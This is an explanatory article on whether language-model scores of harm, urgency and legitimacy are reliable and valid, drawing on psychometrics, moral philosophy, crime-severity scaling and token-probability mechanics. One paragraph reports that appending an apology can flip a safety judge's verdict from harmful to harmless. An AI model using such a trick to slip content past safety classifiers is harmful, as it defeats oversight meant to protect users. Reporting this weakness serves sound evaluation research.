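# Do the numbers that language models assign to harm, urgency and legitimacy measure anything?

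## What is being scored, and what do reliability and validity mean?

Companies and researchers now often use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to score how harmful, urgent, wrong or legitimate something is. The item might be a forum post, a patient's note or another model's answer, and the score feeds an evaluation, a filter or a queue, often before any person has read the item. Harm, urgency, wrongness and legitimacy are normative qualities, which means that to ascribe one is to judge that something is good or bad, right or wrong, or ought to be done. Whether a number can measure such a quality is partly a philosophical question, but it is also an ordinary question about measurement. Psychologists, educational testers and political scientists had worked out most of the vocabulary for discussing measurement long before language models existed.

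When a model rates the harm in a message as 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, a person who acts on that score probably assumes four things. The first is that the model would give the same message a 7 on a second run. The second is that the steps are even, so that 7 is worse than 6 by as much as 6 is worse than 5. Anybody who averages harm scores over a thousand messages relies on this. The third is that another model's 7 would mean the same, since otherwise two companies that use different models cannot compare their figures. The fourth is that the score reflects the harm in the message and not some other quality, such as rudeness. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. For example, a model might return 7 on every run for a message that is rude but harmless.

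### From a quality to a number

A construct is the quality that a score is supposed to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) attribute many of the harms caused by computer systems to a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into numbers. One of their cases uses the same scale as the harm question. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool in the US justice system, scores defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending, which its documentation defines as a new arrest within two years. The score therefore misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts arrests of people who did nothing, and readers can't detect either error from the number alone.

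*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critique of language models as evaluators, borrows a finer set of steps from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The first step is the background concept, which for harm is everything that people mean by the word. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, the definition they will use, such as "physical injury to somebody, if a reader acts on the message". They then choose a measure, which is the scoring procedure, and it produces a score, such as 7. Errors can enter with the definition, before the model scores anything. Under the definition above, a message that humiliates a teenager in front of a whole school deserves a low score, and a better model would only give that low score more consistently.

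A model rater is a language model that scores items on request. The measure includes the model, the wording of the question, the scale and any rubric (written instructions defining each point on the scale). When a model rater scores another model's output, researchers call it an LLM judge. Most of the research concerns LLM judges that score the quality of text, such as its fluency or relevance, so many findings used to assess harm scores come from studies of text quality and may not apply to harm.

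An ordinal scale gives only order, like finishing places in a race, where the gap between first and second may be a second or a minute. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps between numbers stand for equal differences. Asking "how harmful is this, from 1 to 10?" does not create an interval scale, even though the numerals are evenly spaced. If the scores are only ordinal, a message scored 2 and another scored 8 may not add up to the same harm as two messages scored 5, although both pairs average 5.

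### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent scores are when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of a ruler, and treat each reading of a person's height as the true height plus an error. Averaging many readings gives a result close to the true height if the errors scatter evenly around zero, but not if the first two centimetres of the ruler have broken off, because every reading is then two centimetres too high. Chehbouni and colleagues follow Adcock and Collier in treating random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors, like the broken ruler's, as a problem of validity. As an example of random error that should have caused concern, Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York schoolteacher with more than 26 years' experience, whose effectiveness a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

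With a model rater, "nothing relevant has changed" can mean that the same question is repeated, that it is reworded, or that a different model answers it. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses rewording as its test, and compares a judge with people only after the judge passes.

Statisticians usually express reliability as a ratio:

reliability = variance of the true scores ÷ (variance of the true scores + variance of the errors)

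Variance is a measure of spread. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates the reliability ratio with made-up measurements of how far six people's spines bend. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 ÷ (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43. Because the variance of the true scores depends on the items being rated, a set of very similar items lowers the ratio even if the rater makes exactly the same errors as before.

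A standard reliability coefficient can be badly misleading about how accurate a model judge is. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. On the 180 answers with usable output, the coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a flawless judge would have scored about the same as the model. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at its measured 4.72%, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed from one another. Separate error rates described the judge better. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were there. Zhu tested science answers, not harmful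 messages, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a rule of thumb that reliability above 0.7 is acceptable, and treats low reliability as a sign that the model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that reliability also depends on how varied the scored samples were. That seems right, so a reliability of 0.6 on a batch of near-identical complaints may be no worse than 0.8 on a batch that ranges from birthday wishes to bomb threats.

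### Validity

*AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), separates reliability from construct validity with the example of a bathroom scale that reads 70 kg whoever steps on it. The scale is reliable, because its readings are perfectly consistent, but it is useless. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. The textbook treats validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. For example, the same harm score might support "this message is worse than that one" but not "this message is bad enough to remove". Theorists disagree about what validity is, but they agree a fair amount on what counts as evidence for it.

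Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and sort the evidence for it into seven kinds, five of which matter most for a harm score. Content validity is how fully the score covers what counts as harm, so a score that picks up threats but misses fraud has less of it. Convergent validity is correlation with other measures of the same construct that people already have some reason to trust, such as the ratings of experienced moderators. Discriminant validity requires that the scores vary with other qualities only as far as those qualities are related to harm, so a score that rises with every swear word is suspect. Predictive validity is how well the scores predict things that should be related to harm but weren't used in the scoring, such as whether the people who received the message later asked for help. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores. If a harm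 filter mostly silences people who are describing abuse they suffered, that counts against the measure itself. The other two are face validity, which is whether the scores look plausible, and hypothesis validity, which is whether they support what people already have good reason to believe about the construct.

One bad proxy can fall under several of these headings at once. Jacobs and Wallach describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that selected patients for extra care, using the expected cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Black patients often had less access to care, so less was spent on them at the same level of need. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, and Black and white patients with the same expected cost were not equally healthy. A system like this could predict costs perfectly and still misjudge need, so accuracy on the proxy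 is weak reassurance.

Chehbouni and colleagues find that research on model raters has mostly checked reliability and convergent validity, testing the second by correlating the model's scores with people's. They doubt that the human scores are good enough to validate a model against. Their example is SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings that many papers use to validate LLM judges. The human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 and compared five summaries at a time. Later papers had models score single summaries or pairs, on scales that included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. One paper gave no definition of fluency, and another confused poor fluency with a speech disorder. A correlation between the human and model scores is therefore hard to interpret, because they may not measure the same thing. Harm is harder to rate than fluency, because people disagree about how to define it as well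 as which cases count.

There is less evidence on discriminant validity, but some of it concerns a normative quality, harmfulness. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant on safety judges, the models that screen text for harmful content. Adding an apology to a text could change a judge's verdict from harmful to harmless, even though an apology does not make dangerous content any safer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which judges are highly consistent but respond little when the construct they are meant to score changes.

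### Agreement in numbers

Studies of model raters report a handful of statistics, and the choice among them matters more than it may seem. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order counts, which suits an ordinal scale. Neither registers whether two raters gave the same score. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that five messages have true harm scores, and that a rater always goes 2 points too high:

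| Message | True harm | Rater's score | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| B | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| C | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| D | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| E | 8 | 10 | +2 |

Both correlations equal exactly 1, yet the rater scores every message wrong. The errors come from the rater threshold, which is how strongly an item must show the quality before a rater gives it a high score. This rater's threshold is low. (Severity is different and means how bad the harm is.) The error is harmless for a moderator who works through the worst messages first, because the order is right. It matters when there is a cut-off, a score at which the decision changes. If a platform blocks everything from 7 upwards, it would block only E using the true scores, but would also block D using the rater's scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology paper on how people rate faces, makes the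 same distinction between picking the top and bottom of a ranking and picking whatever passes a fixed score.

The intraclass correlation can take account of such an offset. It is roughly the reliability ratio again, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. Koo and Li list ten forms of it, and the most important choice here is between consistency and absolute agreement. The consistency form ignores a constant gap between two raters (y = x + c), while the absolute-agreement form counts any gap as disagreement (it requires y = x). On the five messages, the single-rater value is 1 for consistency and 0.78 for absolute agreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, since a consistency value above the agreement value indicates a systematic error.

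Even 0.78 overstates how good this rater is. Under Koo and Li's rule of thumb, values between 0.75 and 0.9 are good, but they intend the rule for samples of at least thirty varied items and apply it to the margin of error around the estimate. The figure also depends on how spread out the messages' true scores are, as Zhu's did. If the true scores were 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 and the error stayed at 2 points, absolute agreement would fall from 0.78 to 0.33.

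Cohen's kappa handles categories, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and corrects for luck. Two raters who each flag one message in twenty at random will agree on 90.5% of messages, nearly always because neither flagged anything. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the most that was left to gain:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

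If the two raters agree on 95% of messages, kappa is 0.045 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.47, which is much less impressive than 95%. In its basic form, kappa counts only exact matches, so on a ten-point scale it treats 7 against 8 as no better than 1 against 10. For the five messages in the table, kappa is slightly below zero. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight model judges, sensibly lists accuracy, kappa and Spearman's correlation together as its measures.

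Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters and allows missing data. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In one of the paper's examples, two observers give the same yes-or-no answer on six items out of ten, and alpha is only 0.095. The user must also decide what kind of scale the scores form, because this determines how much weight each disagreement gets. For plain categories, all disagreements count equally. For an interval scale, each counts by the square of the difference between the two scores, and for an ordinal scale, the weight depends on how many ratings fall between them. On the five messages, alpha is −0.07 if the scores are treated as categories and 0.74 if they are treated as an interval scale. Reporting the higher figure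 therefore assumes that the steps between harm scores are equal.

All these statistics compare one set of scores with another, which may come from people or from other models. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities of language models, uses several LLM judges and finds high agreement among them on a dimension called defense and markedly lower agreement on harm. It treats validation by human experts as a separate requirement, because judges can agree with one another but not with experts, for example if they all score rudeness as harm.

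## Can a quality such as harm or legitimacy be measured at all?

Checking a harm score against expert opinion helps only if experts can be right or wrong about harm. If "harmful" just meant whatever people dislike, a model and a panel of experts could agree perfectly without measuring anything. Psychologists faced this problem with anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. They have given three main accounts of what makes a score a measure, and a harm score can qualify under one but not another.

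### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote for testers who had no measure they fully trusted to check a test against. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the system of laws that connect it to other things, at least some of them observable. A test measures the construct so far as its scores behave as the network predicts. In their hypothetical example, scores on a test of proneness to anxiety correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If the theory of anxiety predicts the first two correlations and doesn't predict correlations with class or career aims, the tester can be fairly confident that the test measures proneness to anxiety.

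For a harm score, somebody would have to write down the laws that relate it to other things. These might be that messages with higher scores cause more distress in the people who receive them and lead to more calls to the police, and that a swear word in a birthday greeting makes no difference to the score. A good network of laws can also justify trusting a measure over the judgements it was first based on. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched how hot things felt. The readings then turned out to be more regular than the feelings, a theory of heat explained why, and people no longer correct thermometers by touch. A harm score supported only by its correlation with human ratings can't be trusted over those ratings, because when the two disagree, there is no other evidence of which is wrong.

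In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick defines validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it. The evidence includes the social consequences of using the score, but Messick distinguishes bad consequences of an accurate score from those of a faulty one. If a harm filter removes more posts by one ethnic group than by another because its score responds to the group's dialect, the measure is faulty. If the group's posts are in fact more harmful, the measure may be sound, and how to handle the difference is a policy question. Telling these cases apart requires a view of what counts as harm, and Messick acknowledges that what belongs to a complex construct is often contentious.

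Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that a test measures an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Correlation is not enough. On a forum where nearly every harmful message contains swearing, a program that counts swear words would correlate strongly with harm, but it would give a politely worded death threat a zero.

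*Intervention*, a textbook chapter from Stanford's AIMS Lab, applies this causal account to AI benchmarks by drawing arrows from causes to scores. An arrow should run from a model's ability to its score. Arrows from the prompt's formatting, or from test questions that leaked into the training data, are threats to validity. The chapter counts a benchmark as valid only if every systematic path to the score runs through the ability. This standard is stricter than the two conditions, which a harm score could meet even if swear words also affected it. It is probably impossible to meet, but it is more useful for identifying what can go wrong.

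Some theorists would drop the question. According to Ramminger and Jacobs in *Exploring perspectives on validity in conceptual psychometrics*, Borgstede and Eggert regard talk of validity as an appeal to unscientific folk psychology. Their view doesn't help somebody who has to act on a harm score, because that person wants to know about harm in the ordinary sense.

### Can a value cause a score?

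The causal account is the hardest one for a normative quality to satisfy. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether acts can have a property of wrongness, and those who think they can disagree about whether it causes anything. In 1977 Gilbert Harman asked readers to imagine turning a corner and seeing some youths set fire to a cat. You would judge at once that this was wrong. Harman argued that the fire, the cat's pain and your upbringing are enough to explain your judgement, without any further fact that the act was wrong. Nicholas Sturgeon replied in the 1980s that the wrongness does help to explain it. He argued that if the act had not been wrong, it would have been a different act, perhaps one that caused no pain, and you wouldn't have condemned it.

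Sturgeon's reply suggests testing whether the score would have been different if the message had not been harmful. This test doesn't depend on which side of the argument was right. Making a harmful message harmless means changing some ordinary fact, such as whether it contains a threat or who will read it. If the model can detect such facts, its score can vary with harm, whatever harm ultimately is.

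A second difficulty is that most of the harm a message does comes after the model has scored it, and a later event can't cause an earlier score. Instructions for making nerve gas might get a 9 even if nobody ever follows them. The text's tendency to lead to injury can cause the 9, because the text already has that tendency when the model scores it, just as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it. So the construct has to be the risk of harm, and a score for that risk could meet both conditions that Borsboom and colleagues set.

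One could restate wrongness in a similar way, as "breaks this list of rules" or "most adults in this country would condemn it". Both properties exist, vary from case to case and could plausibly affect a model's scores. But choosing a definition is a value judgement that the causal account doesn't settle.

### Scaling the seriousness of crimes

Psychologists have been assigning numbers to how bad things are for about a century. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. In each pair, 266 students at the University of Chicago underlined the offence they thought more serious, without giving either one a number.

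The numbers came from how the students split. Thurstone assumed that the perceived seriousness of an offence varies around an average, in the shape of a bell curve. If two offences have nearly the same average, the curves overlap and people divide almost evenly. If the averages are far apart, nearly everybody picks the same one. The split therefore indicates the distance:

distance between two offences = z(p) × spread of the perceived difference

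Here p is the proportion who call the first offence worse, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. An even split gives a z of 0, a 55% majority gives 0.13 and a 90% majority gives 1.28. So if 90% say A is worse than B, and 55% say B is worse than C, the gap between A and B is about ten times the gap between B and C, assuming equal spreads. Thurstone used each offence's comparisons with all the others to place it on the scale, and set the zero at vagrancy, which came out as the least serious.

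We can then check the scale by using it to predict how the students split over each pair of offences. Seduction, then a crime in many US states, had a value of 2.273 and forgery 1.562, a difference of 0.711. Thurstone estimated a separate spread for each offence, and the combined spread for this pair is about 0.75. Dividing the difference by the combined spread gives a z of 0.94, so 83% of the students should have called seduction worse, and 82% did. Other predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9, which is still good for a single scale that has to reproduce 171 proportions.

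If the assumptions hold, this is an interval scale, which ratings from 1 to 10 don't provide. But its zero is arbitrary, so it can't show that one crime is twice as serious as another. It also depends on people disagreeing. If everybody prefers one answer, z is infinite and the distance can't be calculated. Trynes (1993) had this problem in a New Zealand study of ten crimes that ranged from murder to possession of cannabis. So many of the 78 participants gave the same answers that Trynes had to switch to a method designed for incomplete data. A language model that gives the same answer every time would cause the same problem.

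Thurstone's scale measured seriousness "as judged", and Thurstone allowed that the students' ordering might be quite wrong by some objective standard. The judgements also depended on when they were made. About seventy years later, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same pairs and definitions to 260 college students and found a correlation of 0.51 with the original values. Stone called the similarity remarkable, which seems generous, since at that correlation the old values account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones. The later students judged both bootlegging and seduction less serious. Prohibition was in force in 1927, so the drop for bootlegging may reflect a change in the law as much as a change in values, and the scale values alone don't show how much each contributed.

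Other researchers asked people for numbers directly. In 1964 the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang used ratings by police officers, judges and students to build an index of delinquency, in which a minor injury counted 1 and a death 26. *National Survey of Crime Severity* (Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues, 1985) extended the idea to the American public, with a 1977 survey that described 204 events. Respondents could give an event any number, however high. The researchers combined the answers with geometric means, which reduce the influence of very large answers, and converted them to ratio scores. Mises Wire's *An Approach to Assessing Crime Severity* reports that 60,000 people each rated 25 events, and lists some of the scores: 0.6 for trespassing in a backyard, 1.5 for a shove that needed no medical treatment, 3.2 for breaking into a building and stealing $10 worth of property,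 and 4.9 for snatching a handbag with $10 in it.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US agency that published the survey, suggested that such scores could help to judge sentences, allocate resources and show whether crime is rising and by how much. The last use requires adding scores, and it is doubtful that the totals are meaningful. By simple addition, a break-in and a shove come to 4.7, almost as bad as one snatched handbag. In Sellin and Wolfgang's index, 26 minor injuries equal a death. People who rate events one at a time have not endorsed either comparison. A company that totals the harm scores of a million messages also assumes that scores can be added, usually without saying so.

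### Outrage and dollars

The best evidence that people can share a moral judgement and still disagree about the number comes from research on punitive damages, the sums that US juries award to punish a defendant. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) studied how 899 people eligible for jury service judged personal injury cases (the sample size is from a companion paper on the same data, *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997). The researchers collected ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, of how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was and how severely it deserved punishment, and they also collected awards in dollars. They then simulated juries by combining the answers of randomly chosen groups of twelve.

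Ratings of outrage and punishment were fairly uniform. Simulated juries made up only of men, women, rich people, poor people, or members of one racial group would have ranked the cases in much the same way. The dollar awards were erratic. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to people having to turn their judgements into dollars, which have no upper limit, without a shared sense of how many dollars a given amount of outrage is worth. The size of the defendant firm also strongly affected the awards.

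Part of the contrast comes from the scales, since two people can't be more than 6 points apart on a scale from 0 to 6. But that limit doesn't explain why the groups ranked the cases in the same order, and agreement was stronger on the ranking than on the absolute numbers. People who saw a case on its own tended to place it near the middle of the scale. If model raters, which often score messages one at a time, do the same, a middling score may partly reflect the lack of anything to compare the message with.

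All the cases concerned faulty products, and Sunstein and colleagues left open whether people would agree as much about sexual harassment or racial discrimination. Exxon, which was then fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for the research, although the researchers state that the company is not responsible for the conclusions. Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral judgements are too personal for any scale. It suggests that when messages are scored for harm, their order will be more reliable than the scores themselves.

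### Objections to a single number

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of essentially contested concepts, including democracy and art. Calling a country a democracy is partly praise, and the concept has several parts, such as elections, equality and participation. People who weigh these parts differently can argue indefinitely, with decent reasons on each side. If legitimacy and harm are like this, every rubric for scoring them favours one disputed interpretation over others. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that public validation of a construct is impossible unless its users accept largely the same network of laws relating it to observations and other constructs. For example, if one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test works may persuade the first that it doesn't.

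The usual reply is to narrow the concept to a stated definition, such as "risk of physical injury", and measure that. But anybody who sees a column headed "harm" will supply their own meaning, and the model may also depart from the stated definition. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues in which language models often applied a different interpretation of a criterion from the one in the prompt. That work was on text quality, and there is no obvious reason to expect models to follow the prompt more closely for a word as contested as harm. A more modest reply is that people who disagree about the definition still agree on many cases, such as that a bomb threat is more harmful than a rude joke.

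A different objection is that harm has several dimensions, including how bad the injury would be, how likely it is and how many people it would affect. Suppose message A describes a way to poison somebody that would almost certainly fail, while message B would probably lead its readers into modest debt. A scores 10 for severity and 2 for likelihood, and B scores 4 and 7. A is worse if we average the two scores (6 to 5.5), but B is worse if we multiply them (28 to 20). A model rater that returns one number may be combining these dimensions, but nobody has specified how, and we can't tell from the score.

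One could answer that useful numbers often combine unlike things. A consumer price index, for example, combines the prices of bread and rent using weights that statisticians chose for a purpose. Psychometricians distinguish this kind of index, which is made up of its components, from a measure of an attribute that causes the components. A harm index would not be a measure in the second sense, but that matters little if its users know the weights and can argue about them. When a model gives only a single score, users don't know the weights and so can't argue about them.

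We can also test whether one dimension is enough. If people judge offences on several dimensions at once, a majority may rate A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, which no single scale can reproduce. Thurstone's scale reproduced most of the choices fairly well. He singled out a small mismatch between homicide and rape. When the students compared the two directly, 56% called homicide worse, but the scale as a whole put rape slightly higher.

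In work on the science of well-being, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a claim mixed if it is empirical but defines at least one of its terms in a way that presupposes a value judgement. "Posts on this forum became more harmful after the rules changed" is a mixed claim, because it reports a trend and also assumes a view of what counts as harm. The risk is that researchers pass off their own values as findings. Well-being defined without values would no longer be the thing people care about, so Alexandrova recommends that researchers keep the value judgements but state them, check whether they are controversial, and give the people affected a say in them. A company can do this for a rubric it writes, but it is much harder for the value judgements a model learned in training, because nobody wrote those down.

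### Legitimacy

Legitimacy shows most clearly how a rubric can go wrong before any model has read it. When sociologists call a government legitimate, they often mean, as Max Weber did, that the people under it believe in its authority. When political philosophers do so, they usually mean that it has the right to rule. These can come apart completely. Suppose a rubric says that 10 stands for an authority that "enjoys broad public acceptance and holds power rightfully", and 1 for an authority with neither. Suppose too that a rater gives the two parts equal weight:

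| Authority | Acceptance | Right to rule | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A popular general who took power in a coup | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| A fairly elected council that most residents distrust | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

A reader learns almost nothing from the identical scores, because the council may need to win back trust while the general may need to hold an election or leave.

Researchers can measure acceptance in fairly ordinary ways, by asking people whether they feel obliged to obey and by checking whether they pay their taxes, although answers given under a military ruler need some caution. But people who agree on every fact about a government can still disagree about whether it has the right to rule. Some philosophers hold that this right comes from the consent of the governed, and others that it comes from democratic procedure. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate for people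 if following it helps them act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. An unelected food-safety agency with real expertise might pass Raz's test and fail a strictly democratic one. A survey can't show which test is correct, but a rater could still score whether an authority meets a published standard, such as holding regular elections with a secret ballot.

The two questions are related because, on a consent theory, acceptance is part of what gives a government its right to rule, at least if the acceptance is free and informed. But this makes it more important to score them separately, since whether acceptance counts towards the right is itself disputed. Ordinary validation can also favour the wrong measure. If a developer keeps whichever legitimacy score best predicts obedience and protest, that score will probably measure acceptance, even if it is labelled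 "right to rule". In many practical settings, "legitimate" has neither meaning. In an email filter, for example, it means that a message isn't a scam.

### Harm and urgency

Harm is easier to measure because some of its effects can be counted. Researchers can count injuries, stolen money and days off work, and in principle they can check whether messages with higher scores are followed by more of them. A harm score could therefore have something like the network that Cronbach and Meehl wanted. It might even reveal some of its human raters' mistakes, for example by being high for a type of scam that looks harmless to them. Deciding which effects count as harm and how to weigh them still requires value judgements. Researchers cannot use hospital records to determine whether being offended is a harm. Measuring harm also requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. A message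 that persuades somebody to leave a job may have cost them a salary or saved them from a breakdown.

Urgency depends on what is at stake and how quickly it could be lost. One reasonable definition is how much would be lost by waiting, say, another hour. A parking meter with two minutes left leaves very little time, but only a fine is at stake. A slow-growing tumour may threaten someone's life, yet an hour's delay may make it no worse. A severe allergic reaction is urgent because it threatens a life and leaves little time. On this definition, a hopeless case is not urgent, however terrible it is, because acting within the hour would not change the outcome.

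Much of what makes something urgent is factual, since people can observe how fast a condition gets worse and whether early help makes a difference. But comparing an hour's risk to somebody's eyesight with an hour's risk to somebody's home takes a value judgement, as comparing harms does. The urgency of a message can also change while its text stays the same. "There's smoke coming under the door" should get a high score now and perhaps none tomorrow, so a model given the words without the time they were sent lacks part of what it needs to measure urgency.

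## How does a language model arrive at a number, and does it repeat it?

A language model writes a harm score the same way it writes any other text, by predicting what comes next. Its internal calculations may well track harm in some way, but the score it outputs is a likely continuation of the prompt. Several scores are often plausible continuations, and the one a user sees depends on how the software selects among them.

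### From a prompt to a score

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The model then calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the better the token fits as the next piece of text. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

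If the prompt asks for a number and nothing else, nearly all the probability normally falls on score tokens such as "7" and "8". A little may go to other tokens, such as "The" starting a sentence, so researchers divide each score's probability by the total for all the scores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does the same for yes-or-no verdicts, after adding together the probabilities of tokens that express the same verdict. Some models split 10 into the tokens "1" and "0", so on a scale of 1 to 10 the probability of "1" covers both the lowest score and the highest.

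Finally, the software picks one token. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax step, controls how random this choice is. Suppose that at temperature 1 the scores 6, 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05. The software draws a score at random using these probabilities, so two runs will match 37.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the probability of a 7 rises to 0.54. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the score should be 7 on every run.

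### The most likely score or the average

The simplest way to read these probabilities is to take the most likely score (the mode). Another is to run the model several times and average the scores. A third is to calculate the mean directly, by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results. The table shows what happens to the mode and the mean if a probability of 0.05 moves from 7 to 8.

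| Score | Probability | After the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Most likely score** | 7 | 8 |
| **Mean** | 7.40 | 7.45 |

The mode jumps by a whole point, while the mean barely changes. The mode can also stay the same when the probabilities change a lot, since it can be 7 whether the probability of a 7 is 0.45 or 0.99. According to *TrustJudge* (2025), this loss of information is a main reason a judge's scores can contradict its own head-to-head comparisons.

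The probability-weighted mean became known through *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which used it to score summaries and dialogue. Without the weighting, one score, such as 3 out of 5, often dominated, and models gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. On summaries, the weighting raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4.

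Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most likely score with the mean of the distribution on pairs of responses where people had already chosen the better one. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, partly because it broke ties. When GPT-4o scored responses separately from 1 to 9, the most likely scores were equal for 17% of pairs in one test set, and the mean picked the better response in about 72% of those pairs. The mean helped less on safety questions, which are the closest to harm. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 89.7% on safety questions and from 80.3% to 88.0% on reasoning questions. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat the most likely score.

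The mean treats the steps between scores as equal, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. It can also hide a split. Suppose a message could be either a joke between friends or a real threat, and a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a score of 4 and 0.5 to a score of 10. The mean is 7, the same as for a message that the model would score 7 every time, but a moderator would probably want to tell these two cases apart. A probability of 0.40 on 8 is also only the chance that the model will write an 8, not the chance that 8 is the right score.

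### Reasoning first, and hidden probabilities

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and the score then depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "this is a credible threat", nearly all the probability may fall on 9, although another run might produce different reasoning and a 6. The score probabilities from a single run don't capture this uncertainty, so estimating it requires running the whole process several times.

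Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing. When GPT-4o gave a brief explanation before its score, the average standard deviation of its probability distribution over scores fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on a 1-to-9 scale. Taking the mean of the distribution as the score was more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models, so this may not hold for newer models that reason at length.

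Reasoning can also change the score, so scores collected with and without it are not interchangeable. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked models about patients who needed a kidney transplant after damaging their health, for example by smoking. The answers ran from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", which the researchers coded from 1 to 5. For seven models that could run with or without extended reasoning, turning it on raised the average rating of a patient's responsibility for not getting the kidney by 0.56 points.

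Some providers hide token probabilities or show only part of them. *Auditing the Judge* describes a commercial service that shows the 20 most likely tokens, which is usually enough for a scale from 1 to 10 but can't cover one from 1 to 100. If a provider shows no probabilities, the user has to estimate them by sampling. GPT-4 didn't provide them in 2023, so Liu and colleagues ran G-Eval on it by asking for each score 20 times at temperature 1. For the probabilities in the table, 20 samples give a mean with a standard error of about 0.16, which is precise enough to distinguish 7.4 from 8.4 but not from 7.45.

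Averaging several of a model's scores doesn't always bring its ranking closer to that of human experts. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score summaries. Averaging ten samples raised the rank correlation with experts from 0.339 to 0.397 on a scale from 1 to 5, but lowered the correlation from 0.428 to 0.389 on a scale from 1 to 10. The averaged samples came from temperature 1 and the single scores from temperature 0, so temperature may explain part of the difference.

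### Preferences for particular numbers

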